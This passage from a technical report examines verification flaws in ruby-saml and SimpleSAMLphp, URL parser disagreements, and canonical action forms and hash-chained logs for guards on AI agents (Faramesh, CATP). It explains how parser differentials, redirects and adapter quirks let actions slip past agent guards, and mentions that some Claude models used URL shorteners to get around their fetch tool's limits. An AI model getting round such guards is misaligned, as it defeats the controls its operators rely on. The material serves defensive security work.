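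The remedy is harder to apply when verification happens in a separate product, such as a gateway in front of the application. For that case, they suggest that the verifier mark the verified elements with a random value of $l$ bits and send the value along. The application accepts only elements that carry the mark. An attacker then has to forge a signature, with probability $p_{\mathrm{sig}}$, or guess the mark, so the chance of success is at most

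$$\max\{p_{\mathrm{sig}},\ 2^{-l}\}$$

An attacker cannot feasibly guess a 128-bit value. But in practice, SAML's rules on document structure do not allow the extra attribute, so an application that enforces them would reject the marked message.

### The ruby-saml advisories

The systems vulnerable in 2012 included toolkits from OneLogin, one of them for Ruby. That library, ruby-saml, has had more signature flaws since then. GitLab's *Advisories for Gem/Ruby-Saml package* lists a wrapping flaw from 2017, in which one signature referred to two elements. In a flaw listed under 2019, some SAML libraries lost any text that followed a comment, although the comment did not affect the signature. A 2024 flaw let anyone with one signed document from the identity provider log in as any user.

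GitHub, the code-hosting service, was then considering adopting the library. According to GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*, the company had dropped ruby-saml in 2014 in favour of its own code, but that code had flaws too. It invited selected outside researchers to test ruby-saml and had its security lab review it. One of the outsiders, known as ahacker1, and Peter Stöckli of the lab each noticed that ruby-saml read the document with two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, during a single signature check. The library's developers had apparently added Nokogiri because REXML could not canonicalize.

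The two parsers can build different trees from the same bytes. ruby-saml canonicalized the `SignedInfo` block from Nokogiri's tree and verified the signature on it. It also computed the digest of the assertion in Nokogiri's tree, but compared the result with a digest that REXML had found. If REXML found a different block, $I'$, the check became

$$H(c(e)) = d_{I'} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Verify}(c(I), \sigma) = 1$$

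Both halves of the verification can succeed even when they are unrelated. No signature covers $I'$, so it can contain the digest of an invented assertion. An attacker with any valid signature from the right identity provider could log in as any user. GitHub found that GitLab's product was exploitable and warned the company.

GitHub mainly blames the disconnect between the signature check and the digest check. If the library had read the digest from the `SignedInfo` block it had already verified, it would have been secure in this case even with two parsers.

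ahacker1 reported the first bypass on November 4, 2024. Stöckli found a second one eight days later, which made the planned repair for the first useless. GitHub Security Lab describes the causes as basically identical: one flaw involves document type declarations, an old XML feature, and the other involves namespaces. The library's maintainer, Sixto Martín, learned of both on November 14, but could not remove one of the parsers without breaking programs that relied on it. The repaired versions came out on March 12, 2025, still with both parsers. OSV's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, names versions 1.12.4 and 1.18.0 as fixed. OSV's *GHSA-754f-8gm6-c4r2* (2025) gives the same two versions for the second flaw, CVE-2025-25292.

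On December 8, 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) announced that the fix for CVE-2025-25292 had been incomplete, so version 1.12.4 was still vulnerable and only 1.18.0 was free of the problem. People who had followed the March advisories and chosen 1.12.4 had been exposed for almost nine months while believing they were protected. Fixes can take even longer to reach people who rely on a Linux distribution's packages. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025), last updated on August 17, 2026, lists the library in Ubuntu 24.04 as "Needs evaluation".

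Another advisory from the same day concerns canonicalization itself, which Nokogiri leaves to the library libxml2. When libxml2 receives invalid XML, it may return an empty string instead of the canonical text. According to OSV's *GHSA-x4h9-gwv3-r4m4* (2025), ruby-saml treated the empty string as a successful result and computed its digest. All documents that trigger the fault therefore have the same digest, whatever they contain. OSV adds that if an identity provider had ever signed an empty string, an attacker might reuse that signature. Version 1.18.0 fixes this flaw too, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025) recommends upgrading to it.

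The databases rate all four flaws as critical. They score severity out of 10 under one or both of two versions of a common scale, CVSS:

| Flaw | Published | Cause | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-25291 | March 12, 2025 | Parsers disagree (document type declarations) | – | 9.3 | 1.12.4, 1.18.0 |
| CVE-2025-25292 | March 12, 2025 | Parsers disagree (namespaces) | 9.8 | 9.3 | 1.18.0; 1.12.4 only in part |
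| CVE-2025-66567 | December 8, 2025 | Incomplete repair of CVE-2025-25292 | 9.1 | – | 1.18.0 |
| CVE-2025-66568 | December 8, 2025 | Digest of an empty string | 9.1 | 9.3 | 1.18.0 |

SimpleSAMLphp, whose design had withstood every wrapping attack tested in 2012, also turned out to be vulnerable in December 2025. SimpleSAMLphp's *Signature bypass vulnerability* (2025) reports that a service would accept a fabricated response because of a bug in libxml2, the library that canonicalized the XML. Users can fix this by updating SimpleSAMLphp, or by updating xmlseclibs, the signature library it uses, to version 3.1.4.

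GitHub advised ruby-saml users to install version 1.18.0 and to update any package that includes the library, such as omniauth-saml. It also told developers to make Nokogiri parse strictly and to check its list of errors, since Nokogiri does not stop the program when it meets bad XML. This would have blocked at least one known exploit, though GitHub calls it far from a perfect fix. After checking a signature, a program should take information only from the exact part it verified.

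### Verifying other signed records

Most agent records are in JSON, but the same mistakes are possible. They start with a verifier that returns only a verdict, as in the first half of this sketch:

```python
# The verifier returns only yes or no
if is_valid(message, key):
    act_on(find_approval(message))

# The verifier returns the data it checked, or stops with an error
approval = verify_and_extract(message, key)
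act_on(approval)
```

In the first version, `find_approval` searches the message again and may find a different approval. In the second, the application never goes back to the original message. Formats that sign exact bytes, such as DSSE, make the second version easy to write because they contain no reference to follow. A JSON log entry that mixes a signed approval with unsigned fields is more like XML, because software can verify one part and read another. If a log viewer shows "signature valid" beside a recipient taken from an unsigned summary, the reader will trust a recipient that the signature doesn't cover.

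In a log, someone could copy a signed approval from one entry to another, and its signature would still verify. McIntosh and Austel note that being able to move signed XML this way is useful when several parties process a document, but with approvals it could make one person's consent count for two actions. The signed part should therefore include the ID of the tool call and anything else a reader would otherwise infer from the approval's position.

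As with tool calls, parsing a document only once removes the disagreement behind the March flaws. GitHub, however, lists multiple parsers among the measures that made its own SAML code safer. ruby-saml was vulnerable because it split one check between two parsers. If each parser instead supports a complete check, and the program refuses any document on which the results differ, an attacker needs a forged document that passes both checks with the same result. This takes more computing time, and the program will refuse some legitimate documents.

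GitHub also reduced what its parsers had to handle. A program has to parse an XML document before it can verify it, as with JCS, and SAML allows many structures that real identity providers never send. GitHub first wrote a schema, a formal description of the permitted structure, that covered only what appeared in responses from Microsoft's Entra and from Okta, which made up nearly 85% of its single sign-on traffic. It then tested the schema on live traffic, about a million SAML messages per business day, and added whatever else legitimate messages needed. The final schema allows one assertion per response and signatures in only two places. This method would suit tool calls well, because a given tool expects a small, known set of arguments.

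A program should treat a canonicalization error or a missing signature as a failed check. The empty string went undetected because libxml2 reported a failure with a value that looked like an ordinary result. Raising an error is safer because the program then stops unless someone has deliberately written code to continue. The verifier can also refuse to compute a digest of zero bytes, since no XML element or JSON value has an empty canonical form.

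These flaws are also hard to find in a log. GitHub knew of no reliable way to tell whether anyone had exploited the March flaws, and could only suggest looking for logins from unexpected network addresses. A service that logs only the user's name and "signature valid" writes the same entry for a forged login as for a real one. If it also keeps each response exactly as it arrived, an auditor can recheck the responses with a repaired library and find the forgeries.

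## URLs: one address read as two destinations

When an agent fetches a web page or sends data to an online service, its tool call contains a URL. JSON treats the URL as an ordinary string, so canonical JSON can show that the guard and the executor received the same characters, but each program must still determine which server they identify. Like the two XML parsers in ruby-saml, two URL parsers can interpret the same input differently, and a request can then go to a server that the guard never checked.

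### The parts of a URL

Suppose the office agent downloads the quarterly report from this address:

```
https://reports.example.com:443/2026/q3-report.pdf?lang=en#page=2
```

The scheme, `https`, names the protocol. The host, `reports.example.com`, names the server, and the port, 443, is a numbered channel on that server. The path, `/2026/q3-report.pdf`, and the query, `lang=en`, tell the server what the client is requesting. The fragment, `page=2`, stays with the client, which usually uses it to scroll to a place in the document. A user name and an @ sign can also come before the host, an old feature called userinfo.

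text/plain's *Guidelines for URL Storage and Comparison* (2026), by a member of Microsoft's Defender security team, calls the host the most security-relevant part. Somebody has to register a domain name, whereas whoever runs the site can choose the subdomains, path and query freely. A guard's rules therefore usually list hosts, and an investigator looks for the host in a log to learn who received the data. Userinfo can mislead people because it comes before the host and may resemble a trusted domain. Chromium hides it in the address bar, and Firefox warns about it.

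### Two standards

The IETF's RFC 3986, *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter, 2005), contains a grammar for valid addresses and rules for comparing them. WHATWG, a standards group led by browser makers, continually revises its *URL Standard*. Browsers have to handle many badly written links, so this standard specifies what a parser should do with them.

According to *dippy_gram* (Kallus and Smith, 2023), the main difference is that WHATWG defines error handling, while RFC 3986 leaves it to each programmer. Under WHATWG's rules, a "validation error" does not by itself stop the parser. For example, if a path contains a space, the parser encodes the space as `%20` and continues.

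The standards also differ on what characters mean. In web addresses, WHATWG treats a backslash as a forward slash, but RFC 3986 does not. WHATWG accepts numeric IP addresses in several unusual notations and converts them to four decimal numbers, the only notation RFC 3986 allows. Port 70000 fits the RFC's grammar, but WHATWG rejects any port above 65535. Kallus and Smith conclude that no parser can fully comply with both.

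WHATWG's stated goals included aligning the RFCs with current software and making them obsolete. Blok (2022) objected on the group's issue tracker that the RFCs and WHATWG's newer document cover different things, and that the IETF had not endorsed the newer one. Daniel Stenberg, who created the download tool curl, was pessimistic about merging the two. In *Don't mix URL parsers* (daniel.haxx.se, 2022), he wrote that he knew of nobody working on a merger and partly blamed hostility between the two organizations.

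Many parsers follow neither standard exactly. According to a comparison on daniel.haxx.se, when a URL contains two port numbers, many parsers use the last, some use the first and some report an error. JSON parsers differ in much the same way in handling repeated keys.

### Normalizing a URL

Engineers usually call the canonicalization of URLs normalization. RFC 3986 treats it as a separate step after parsing. WHATWG doesn't use the concept, but PHP's *URL parsing API*, a proposal for the programming language PHP, notes that its parser makes very similar changes as it reads. Here is the RFC's method on a harmless address:

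| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| As received | `HTTPS://Reports.Example.COM:443/2026/drafts/../q%33-report.pdf` |
| Put scheme and host in lowercase | `https://reports.example.com:443/2026/drafts/../q%33-report.pdf` |
| Remove the default port | `https://reports.example.com/2026/drafts/../q%33-report.pdf` |
| Decode unnecessary percent-codes | `https://reports.example.com/2026/drafts/../q3-report.pdf` |
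| Remove dot segments | `https://reports.example.com/2026/q3-report.pdf` |

Schemes and hosts are case-insensitive, and `https` uses port 443 unless the URL specifies another. A percent-code represents a byte as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits, so `%33` is the digit 3. The dot segment `..` means "go up one level", which cancels `drafts`. Decoding comes before removing dot segments because a percent-code can also stand for a period.

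These four steps are safe under RFC 3986, but small variations on them are not. A normalizer can safely decode only the codes for letters, digits, hyphens, periods, underscores and tildes. `%2F` stands for a slash that is part of a name, and decoding it would turn it into a separator between folders. For the same reason, programs must split a URL into its parts before they decode the remaining codes. They must also decode only once. `%25` stands for a percent sign, so `a%2520b.pdf` refers to a file named `a%20b.pdf`. Decoding twice gives `a b.pdf`, a different file.

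Putting the path in lowercase can also change what the URL refers to. Many servers ignore case in paths, but others treat `/Report.pdf` and `/report.pdf` as separate files. Dropping a slash or a question mark from the end of a URL also involves guessing how the server behaves.

Even on this ordinary address, the two standards give different results. WHATWG's parser leaves `%33` in the path unchanged, so its output ends in `q%33-report.pdf`. A guard and a logger could each correctly follow a different standard and store different strings with different digests.

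URL normalization aims to meet only one of the two requirements on a canonical form. If $n$ is the procedure and $u \sim v$ means that two URLs identify the same resource, then

$$n(u) = n(v) \implies u \sim v$$

Different URLs can still lead to the same file. As Berners-Lee and colleagues point out, someone who owns two domains can serve it from both, and comparing the text of the URLs would not reveal this. They chose to accept some missed matches but strictly avoid false ones.

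Security products sometimes match URLs more loosely. According to text/plain, a rule in Microsoft's SmartScreen filter that blocks a site over `https` also blocks it over `http` on any port. This is sensible for a block list, where matching too many URLs is safer than matching too few. On an allow-list, the same looseness would permit connections that nobody had approved. A log should keep the URL exactly as received beside any normalized copy, because a later reader may need a stricter comparison than the one the guard used.

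### Studies of URL parsers

In January 2022, the security companies Claroty and Snyk published a joint study of how software splits URLs into parts. Claroty's *Exploiting URL Parsing Confusion* lists 16 parsers, including curl, Chrome and libraries for Python, Java, PHP, Go and Ruby. The researchers fed them irregular URLs and sorted the disagreements into five classes:

- **Scheme confusion:** the scheme is missing or malformed.
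- **Slash confusion:** the URL has an irregular number of slashes.
- **Backslash confusion:** the URL contains backslashes.
- **URL-encoded data confusion:** the URL contains percent-codes, which some parsers decode where others do not.
- **Scheme mixup:** a program parses a URL without the special rules for its scheme.

Snyk's *URL confusion vulnerabilities in the wild* (2022) counts 15 libraries and leaves out the last class. The researchers searched web applications and open-source libraries for code where such disagreements mattered. They found eight vulnerabilities, all since patched except in some unsupported Flask packages. One was in Clearance, a login library for Ruby. After login, it sends users to the page they had originally requested. Clearance treated certain stored addresses as paths on its own site, but browsers read them as addresses of other sites.

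Claroty's clearest example comes from Log4j, a Java logging library. In December 2021, attackers found they could make it load remote code by getting it to log a particular kind of string. One countermeasure restricted these lookups to a list of allowed hosts, by default only the local machine. The code checked the host with one parser and fetched the address with another. On certain systems, mainly macOS, the parsers could find different hosts in the same URL, so the check could approve the local machine while the request went to an attacker's server. Log4j 2.16.0 fixed this by removing lookups from log messages and disabling the underlying feature by default.

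*Equivocal URLs* (Reynolds, Bates and Bailey, 2022) measured agreement between widely used URL parsers. There were fifteen parsers, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a paper on similar disagreements in a Python data format. Every parser departed from the standards somewhere. The researchers grouped thousands of differences into seven pitfalls. In the worst cases, two clients given the same URL contacted different hosts. The researchers also used such URLs to evade the classifiers of Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, which identify malicious addresses. These services have the same role as a guard in an agent system, since they check an address that another program will open.

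Kallus and Smith, at Dartmouth College, automated the search with a differential fuzzer, a program that generates inputs to find ones that similar programs handle differently. Their fuzzer started with 200 URLs from the test suite of WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, and ran each through six Python parsers. It reported a URL if only some parsers accepted it or if they split it differently. If the parsers agreed but the URL had made at least one of them take a new path through its code, the fuzzer altered the URL and tried again.

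All six parsers accepted a character in the host that both standards forbid. Several passed the port to Python's general number converter, which accepts spaces, plus signs and digits from other scripts. By May 2023, maintainers had patched two of the reported bugs in Python's standard library and one each in the packages urllib3 and rfc3986. Kallus and Smith blame conflicting standards and "a culture of permissiveness".

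All three teams went looking for disagreements, so their results don't show how often ordinary links cause them, though this is probably rare. But a guard also has to handle addresses that an attacker wrote, perhaps on a page the agent has just read, and for those the worst case matters more than the average.

### Parsers in 2025 and 2026

Browsers now read URLs more consistently than they used to. WebKit described how adopting WHATWG's rules changed the destination of links with a missing slash, to match Chrome and Firefox. A link that used to open another website would now open a page on the current one. This is progress, but the same URL can lead to different hosts before and after a software update, so a log should record the parser's version.

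Outside browsers, both standards are still in use. The PHP Foundation's *PHP's New URI Extension* (2025) announced that PHP 8.5 would include one parser for RFC 3986 and another for WHATWG. PHP's old function could report a number from the middle of a path as the port. The new parsers are a clear improvement, but two PHP programs can now read the same URL differently while each follows its own standard. In mid-2026, a developer on WordPress's issue tracker said that PHP's manual recommended both without explaining when to use which.

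Researchers are still finding bugs in individual parsers too. *Ephyra* (2026), a paper on automated testing, lists twelve in Ada, the URL parser in Node.js. Ada's maintainers had fixed five and declined to change one. In one open bug, a function for changing the host could drop the port but report success. *Extremal Testing for Network Software using LLMs* (2025) used language models to write about 400 test cases based on RFC 3986 for five web servers, and found two new bugs in the handling of null bytes and very long addresses.

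This work shows that a guard's author still can't assume another program will read a URL the same way. But none of it repeats the 2022 comparisons on current versions, so we can't tell from it how far disagreement has fallen.

### Recording where the request went

Suppose the guard logs the host as `reports.example.com` and the decision as "allowed". This entry shows only what the guard's parser returned. If the executor's parser returned a different host, neither a signature on the entry nor matching digests of the tool call would reveal the mismatch.

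Stenberg recommends using a single parser, preferably the one in the library that will make the request. Since 2018, curl's library has let applications use its URL parser for this purpose. Where components are written in different languages, he and Snyk recommend parsing the URL only once, as with JSON, and passing the parsed parts to the other components.

When an executor accepts only a complete URL, the guard can build a new one from the parts it approved and discard the original, which gives the next parser less to misread. The guard can also refuse malformed addresses. WHATWG's list of validation errors includes missing slashes, backslashes and percent-codes in the host, which would cover much of what Claroty found. But the standard only encourages programs to report these errors, and a strict guard would refuse some links that work in a browser.

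A correctly parsed URL can still lead elsewhere through a redirect, a server's instruction to fetch a different address. Many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically, so the guard may check only the first address. URL shorteners rely on redirects, and some Claude models have used them to get around their fetch tool's limits. The executor should submit each new address to the guard before fetching it.

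The executor also has to look up the host's IP address in the domain name system, which can return a different address a moment later. If the guard checks that an address lies outside the company's private network, the executor should connect to that address without looking the name up again. Berners-Lee and colleagues advise comparing IP addresses by their numeric value, since the same address can be written in several ways.

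The most useful log entry therefore comes from the executor after it has connected:

```json
{"requested": "https://reports.example.com/2026/q3-report.pdf",
 "contacted": [
   {"host": "reports.example.com", "ip": "192.0.2.10", "port": 443, "status": 302},
   {"host": "files.example.net", "ip": "203.0.113.25", "port": 443, "status": 200}]}
```

Status 302 is a redirect and 200 is a success. A reader can see that the file came from `example.net`, which a rule for `example.com` would not cover. The entry should include the host and the IP address, because many websites can share one address and a domain can change owners. An executor that connects through a proxy, an intermediary that forwards requests, may know only the proxy's address, so the auditor will also need the proxy's log.

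Privacy rules can make these records less exact, because URLs may contain phone numbers, document titles or access codes that some software masks before storage. text/plain warns that masking relies on guesswork, and that records become hard to match if one program doesn't know how another masked them. Masking only the path and query would preserve the contacted host, which is usually the most important part for an investigator.

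Even an exact URL doesn't identify the content the agent received. text/plain's *Beware* (2023) points out that a URL, unlike a digest, isn't tied to particular content, so a server can return something new at the same address at any time. An auditor who opens the logged URL a month later may see a different report from the one the agent downloaded. If the log includes a digest of the downloaded bytes, the auditor can detect the difference, and if a copy was stored, the auditor can also read the original.

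## Canonical forms for agent actions

Canonical JSON and normalized URLs help programs represent the same data in the same way, but they can't be used to show that two different tool calls would do the same thing. Suppose one agent emails the report to Dana by calling `send_email` with an argument named `to`, while another calls `mail_deliver` with an argument named `recipient`. The digests of the two calls differ, but Dana would receive the same message. Two nearly identical calls can also do very different things, for example when a single address in a long list changes.

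A canonical form for actions is meant to represent what a call does, whichever tool the agent uses. The requirement is still $c(x) = c(y) \iff x \sim y$, but $x \sim y$ now means that $x$ and $y$ have the same effect. A company could then write one rule about sending mail and apply it to every mail tool. *SecureGARD* (2026), a framework for controlling agents, bases its rules on effects because a rule about one tool's name does not carry over to another tool that does the same job. *AIRGuard* (2026) reduces each call to a capability, a target, an expected effect and the resource that most directly led the agent to propose the action.

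### Deciding when two actions are equivalent

JSON has a standard that defines which texts hold the same data. Actions have no comparable standard, and for some tools a complete one could not be implemented. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg et al., 2025) studies commands in Bash, the usual command language on Linux. Changing one option can completely alter a command's result, and awk and sed, two text-processing tools with unrelated syntax, can do the same job. Because Bash can express any computation, no program can decide for every pair of commands, before running them, whether they are equivalent.

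If a program could compute a $c$ that met the requirement for every command, it could be used to decide whether any two commands were equivalent by comparing $c(x)$ with $c(y)$. No program can decide this for all commands, so a canonicalizer for arbitrary commands must sometimes give equivalent commands different forms, give the same form to commands that aren't equivalent, or return no form.

To measure how well practical methods work, Westenfelder and colleagues collected 300 tasks with two correct commands each and made 300 mismatched pairs from the same commands.

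| Method | Equivalent pairs found | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three simple comparisons of the text | 20–46% | 60–73% |
| Comparison by a text-embedding model | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 reads both commands | 51% | 76% |
| GPT-4 reads both commands and their output | 91% | 95% |

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's models would probably do better. But the mismatched pairs were easy. The researchers made them by shifting the list of second commands by ten places, so each pair combined commands from two unrelated tasks. A guard faces harder pairs, such as two commands for the same task that differ in one option, and the 95% result is weak evidence about those. Running a command to learn its effect helps a guard only if it can use a disposable copy of the system.

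Whether two commands are equivalent can depend on what the user wants. For a request to print the disk usage of the current folder, Westenfelder and colleagues count `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` as equivalent, although the first prints a plain number and the second a rounded figure with a unit. Either would satisfy a person, but a script that compares the number with a limit might fail on the rounded figure.

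A tool call's effect also depends on the system's state when it runs. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran 128 simulated functions from a widely used test of tool calling, each from many starting states, and compared the state before and after. Seventy-nine functions only read data and 49 changed something. For 16 of those 49, an immediate repeat of the same call could change the state again. Two identical tool calls can therefore have different effects, and a digest of the call alone doesn't distinguish them.

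Comparing final states isn't enough either. The original test checks only the state at the end of each turn, so an agent that deletes a file and recreates it gets the same score as one that leaves it alone. An auditor would want to know about the deletion, since the file was missing for a while and the agent might have stopped before recreating it.

Annotators can disagree about how to describe a function even when they know exactly what it changes. Kovalenko and Redchych labeled which of the 49 functions were destructive and had two language models do the same. All four agreed on 38. The models counted overwriting a file's content as destructive but not removing an empty folder, and the researchers did the opposite. They resolved the disagreements cautiously by calling a function destructive if any annotator did, which gave 24 destructive functions. Anyone designing a canonical form that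 includes a level of risk has to make the same kind of judgment.

In practice, developers choose a rule that suits the job:

- *Don't Overthink It* (2026) converts actions to lowercase and drops extra spaces and final punctuation, so "Go to kitchen." and "go to kitchen" match. This is reasonable for moving around a simulated house. On a Linux server, it would merge two files whose names differ only in case.
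- *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) has a language model judge whether two calls would give the same result. In its example, "NYC" and "New York" are equivalent in a restaurant search. They might not be on a tax form, where "New York" could mean the state.
- *AgentLens* (2026) gives each match a confidence, from 1.0 for identical digests down to 0.70–0.85 for terminal commands of the same type that share more than half of their words. That is useful for comparing how agents solve a task, but permission to delete one folder shouldn't cover a command that is merely similar.

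A program can also return no verdict. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) describes a method for comparing two pieces of code that does this if the specification is incomplete or if it cannot determine which parts of the programs correspond. A guard could then ask a person.

### Faramesh's seven fields

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes the most ambitious of three published designs for agent actions. Faramesh is a guard that makes every decision on a form called the Canonical Action Representation. The form has seven fields:

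| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | The identity on whose behalf the action runs |
| Target | The system the action affects |
| Operation | A verb from a fixed vocabulary |
| Resource | The particular object affected |
| Parameters | The remaining arguments, in standard types |
| Blast radius | How widely the action's impact could spread |
| Context | The environment and other relevant conditions |

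The canonicalizer extracts these details from the agent's proposal and discards the model's reasoning and explanations. It then fills in defaults, replaces synonyms with standard terms and puts the fields in a fixed order. Finally, it computes a digest of the result. The guard and the log use only the canonical form and its digest.

Fatmi's main example is a request to deploy a company's payments service, the software that handles its payments, to production, the live system that customers use. An agent could express this as an English sentence or as either of these calls:

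```json
{"tool": "deploy", "service": "payments", "env": "prod"}
{"action": "release", "target": "payments", "environment": "production"}
```

All three become one action, with the operation `deploy`, the resource `payments`, the environment `production` and a blast radius of `environment`. They therefore have the same digest, and one rule covers them all.

Fatmi requires four properties, or invariants, of any conforming canonicalizer:

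1. **Uniqueness:** every action has exactly one canonical form.
2. **Equivalence collapse:** proposals with equivalent effects have the same form.
3. **Determinism:** field order, defaults and irrelevant details do not affect the result.
4. **Binding:** a cryptographic link ties every decision and execution to one canonical action, so that an auditor can repeat the decision under the same policy and system state.

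The claim about equivalent proposals is the second invariant:

$$I_1 \sim I_2 \implies \mathrm{Canon}(I_1) = \mathrm{Canon}(I_2)$$

This is only half of what a canonical form needs. A canonicalizer that turned every proposal into the word `act` would satisfy all four invariants, and permission for one action would cover every other. After the payments example, Fatmi also requires that any change in meaning produce a different form. No canonicalizer can meet both conditions for arbitrary shell commands, and Faramesh's test workload includes a shell tool. The invariants are best read as goals that a designer can reach for a limited set of tools.

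The payments example treats "release" as a synonym for "deploy", a choice that another company might make differently. At some companies, deploying puts new code on the servers and releasing turns it on for customers, so merging the two would let permission for one cover the other. The proposals also omit which version of the service to deploy, so the same request could install different code in the morning and the afternoon but have the same digest both times. Adding the version number to the parameters would fix this case, but Fatmi acknowledges that canonicalization does not resolve ambiguity in an underspecified request.

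Faramesh's sample trace lists three versions of an email whose body is "ok". One has its fields in a different order, which is harmless. Another has a space after "ok" and an extra field called `meta`. The canonical form drops both the space and the field, and all three versions get the same digest.

Most people would call those emails equivalent, but someone has to define the rule that treats them that way, and the same rule is wrong for other kinds of text. Two spaces at the end of a line create a line break in Markdown, and a space at the end of a password is part of the password. Dropping unknown fields is even riskier, because a tool may later give a meaning to a field that the canonicalizer ignores. A careful designer would set such rules separately for each argument of each tool and would reject unknown fields.

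Once a canonicalizer changes an action, the system must choose which version to run. If the executor runs the agent's original proposal, it sends "ok" with the space while the log contains "ok" without it. Fatmi's control model instead passes the canonical action to the executor, so the approved action is the one that runs. The recipient then gets text that differs slightly from what the model wrote, which is acceptable for a space in this message but would be serious for changes to a code file.

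Fatmi also wants to distinguish actions by intent. In one of the paper's scenarios, a routine notification and a bulk marketing email use identical calls, and Fatmi argues that the guard needs the canonical form to tell them apart. This conflicts with the second invariant, which requires a single form here because identical calls have identical immediate effects. To separate them, the form would need a field for the action's purpose, and the guard would need a trustworthy source for that field other than the agent.

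Faramesh runs an action only once per digest unless a policy allows repeats, so an agent that retries after a network error doesn't pay a bill twice. But a user may want to send the same reminder on Monday and again on Friday. In that case, either the policy must allow the repeat or the context field must include something that differs, such as a date.

In Fatmi's test of determinism, 10,000 inputs with the same meaning all produced the same digest. Fatmi generated the variants by reordering arguments, replacing `prod` with `production`, and making similar planned changes, so the result shows that the canonicalizer handles the differences its author expected. The test doesn't measure how often the canonicalizer gives the same digest to actions that should have different ones, which is the more dangerous error when a digest is used to authorize actions.

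### CATP: recording the action before permission

*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) is more modest. It keeps each tool's own name and doesn't identify when two tools do the same job. It is meant to prove later which policy and which action the guard used when it made a decision.

It works with Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both can call an outside program, known as a hook, before they run a tool. CATP's hook then takes these steps:

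1. An adapter converts the request into a common form containing the name of the agent program, the phase (before or after execution), the tool's name, its input and sometimes a session ID.
2. CATP loads the policy and applies its rules in order. The first rule that matches decides the outcome.
3. CATP computes a digest of the policy and another of the action.
4. It saves the action in a separate file and adds the decision, the rule and both digests to a hash-chained log. It forces both writes to disk.
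5. Only then does it return permission. If a write fails, it blocks the action.

If $J$ is JSON with sorted keys, $A$ the action and $P$ the policy, the two digests are

$$h_A = \mathrm{SHA256}(d_A \mathbin{\|} J(A)) \quad \text{and} \quad h_P = \mathrm{SHA256}(d_P \mathbin{\|} J(P))$$

The sign $\|$ means "followed by". The fixed labels $d_A$ and $d_P$ distinguish the two kinds of digest, as DSSE's type label does for signed data.

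The order of the last two steps matters if the computer crashes. A guard that gave permission first could leave a deleted file with no record of who allowed it. CATP could instead leave a record of permission for an action that never ran, which is also misleading but at least gives an investigator a place to look.

Zhou measured the delay on an Intel-based Mac, with 200 pairs of runs for each agent program. Starting the hook with no policy took a median of about 145 milliseconds with Claude Code and 142 with Codex. Loading and applying a policy, saving the action and writing the log added about 85 milliseconds in both cases. The delay would hardly slow an agent that pauses for several seconds between actions, but it would slow one that makes hundreds of quick calls.

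#### Two argument lists with one digest

CATP's digest protects the action only in the form that the adapter produces. Zhou found that the Codex adapter can lose part of the meaning before that point. The example uses `printf`, a standard command that prints text. Its argument `%s` is a pattern meaning "print a piece of text here", and `printf` repeats the pattern for each further argument. Programs can pass a command as a list, which keeps the arguments separate:

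| Argument list | After the adapter | Output of the original list |
|---|---|---|
| `[printf, %s, "a b"]` | `printf %s a b` | `a b` |
| `[printf, %s, "a", "b"]` | `printf %s a b` | `ab` |

In the top row, `a b` is one argument that contains a space. In the bottom row, `a` and `b` are two arguments, so `printf` prints one directly after the other. The adapter joins each list with spaces, which erases the difference. If $n$ is the adapter and $x$ and $y$ are the two lists, then

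$$n(x) = n(y), \quad \text{so} \quad h_{n(x)} = h_{n(y)}, \quad \text{although} \quad x \not\sim y$$

SHA-256 correctly returns the same hash here, because it receives the same bytes twice. The same fault made ("ab", "c") and ("a", "bc") collide when a logger joined their fields. An auditor who ran the logged text in a shell would get `ab`, which is wrong for the list in the top row. The auditor also could not recover the original list, because CATP omits the agent program's raw request from its evidence in case it contains secrets.

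Zhou found the same behaviour in both releases tested. The demonstration used made-up inputs, and Zhou did not show that the current Codex sends such lists or that anyone could exploit the flaw. The obvious fix is to keep the list as a list, because `["printf","%s","a b"]` and `["printf","%s","a","b"]` remain different in canonical JSON.

That repair can stop some of CATP's rules from working, because they look for patterns in text. In another synthetic test, the Claude Code adapter kept a command as a list, and a rule against a destructive command failed to match it, so CATP allowed the call. The Codex adapter turned the same list into text, and the rule blocked it. Claude Code sends its shell commands as text in practice, so Zhou calls the gap latent. An adapter could compute the digest from the list and build a text version only for the rules, or the rules could work on lists.

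File paths caused a similar problem. Claude Code's tool for writing files has a separate field for the path, so a rule that checks this field can protect a folder of secrets. Codex sends an edit as one block of text with the path inside it. The rule doesn't apply because there is no path field, so CATP allows the edit. Although the two agent programs share one guard and one log format, a policy copied from one to the other may not give the same protection. To fix this, the adapter would have to extract every path from the edit and refuse any edit it couldn't parse.

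#### Receipts that contradicted the log

After a decision, CATP can issue a signed receipt for an outside auditor. The receipt repeats several details from the relevant log entry, including the decision, the tool and the time. It comes with an export that contains the complete normalized action and the log up to that entry.

Zhou tested whether the verifier would detect a mismatch between a receipt and its log entry. Using a temporary test key, Zhou prepared 13 validly signed cases, one with a correct receipt and 12 with a fault, such as a missing export or a detail that contradicted the log. The verifier handled eight cases as expected but wrongly accepted five receipts in which the decision, tool, time, stated reason or matching rule differed from the log entry.

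The verifier had checked that the signature was valid and that the export was the right one, but hadn't compared these five details with the entry. An auditor could therefore have accepted a receipt marked "allowed" for an action that the log listed as denied. Producing such a receipt requires the signing key, so an ordinary attacker couldn't exploit the flaw, but a bug in the program that issues receipts could produce one by accident. Zhou added the five comparisons, and the corrected verifier gave the expected result in all 13 cases on the same inputs.

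A receipt that contained only the entry's digest would leave less room for contradiction, since the auditor would read the decision from the entry itself, but nobody could understand the receipt without the export. Copied fields are convenient for people, but each needs its own check.

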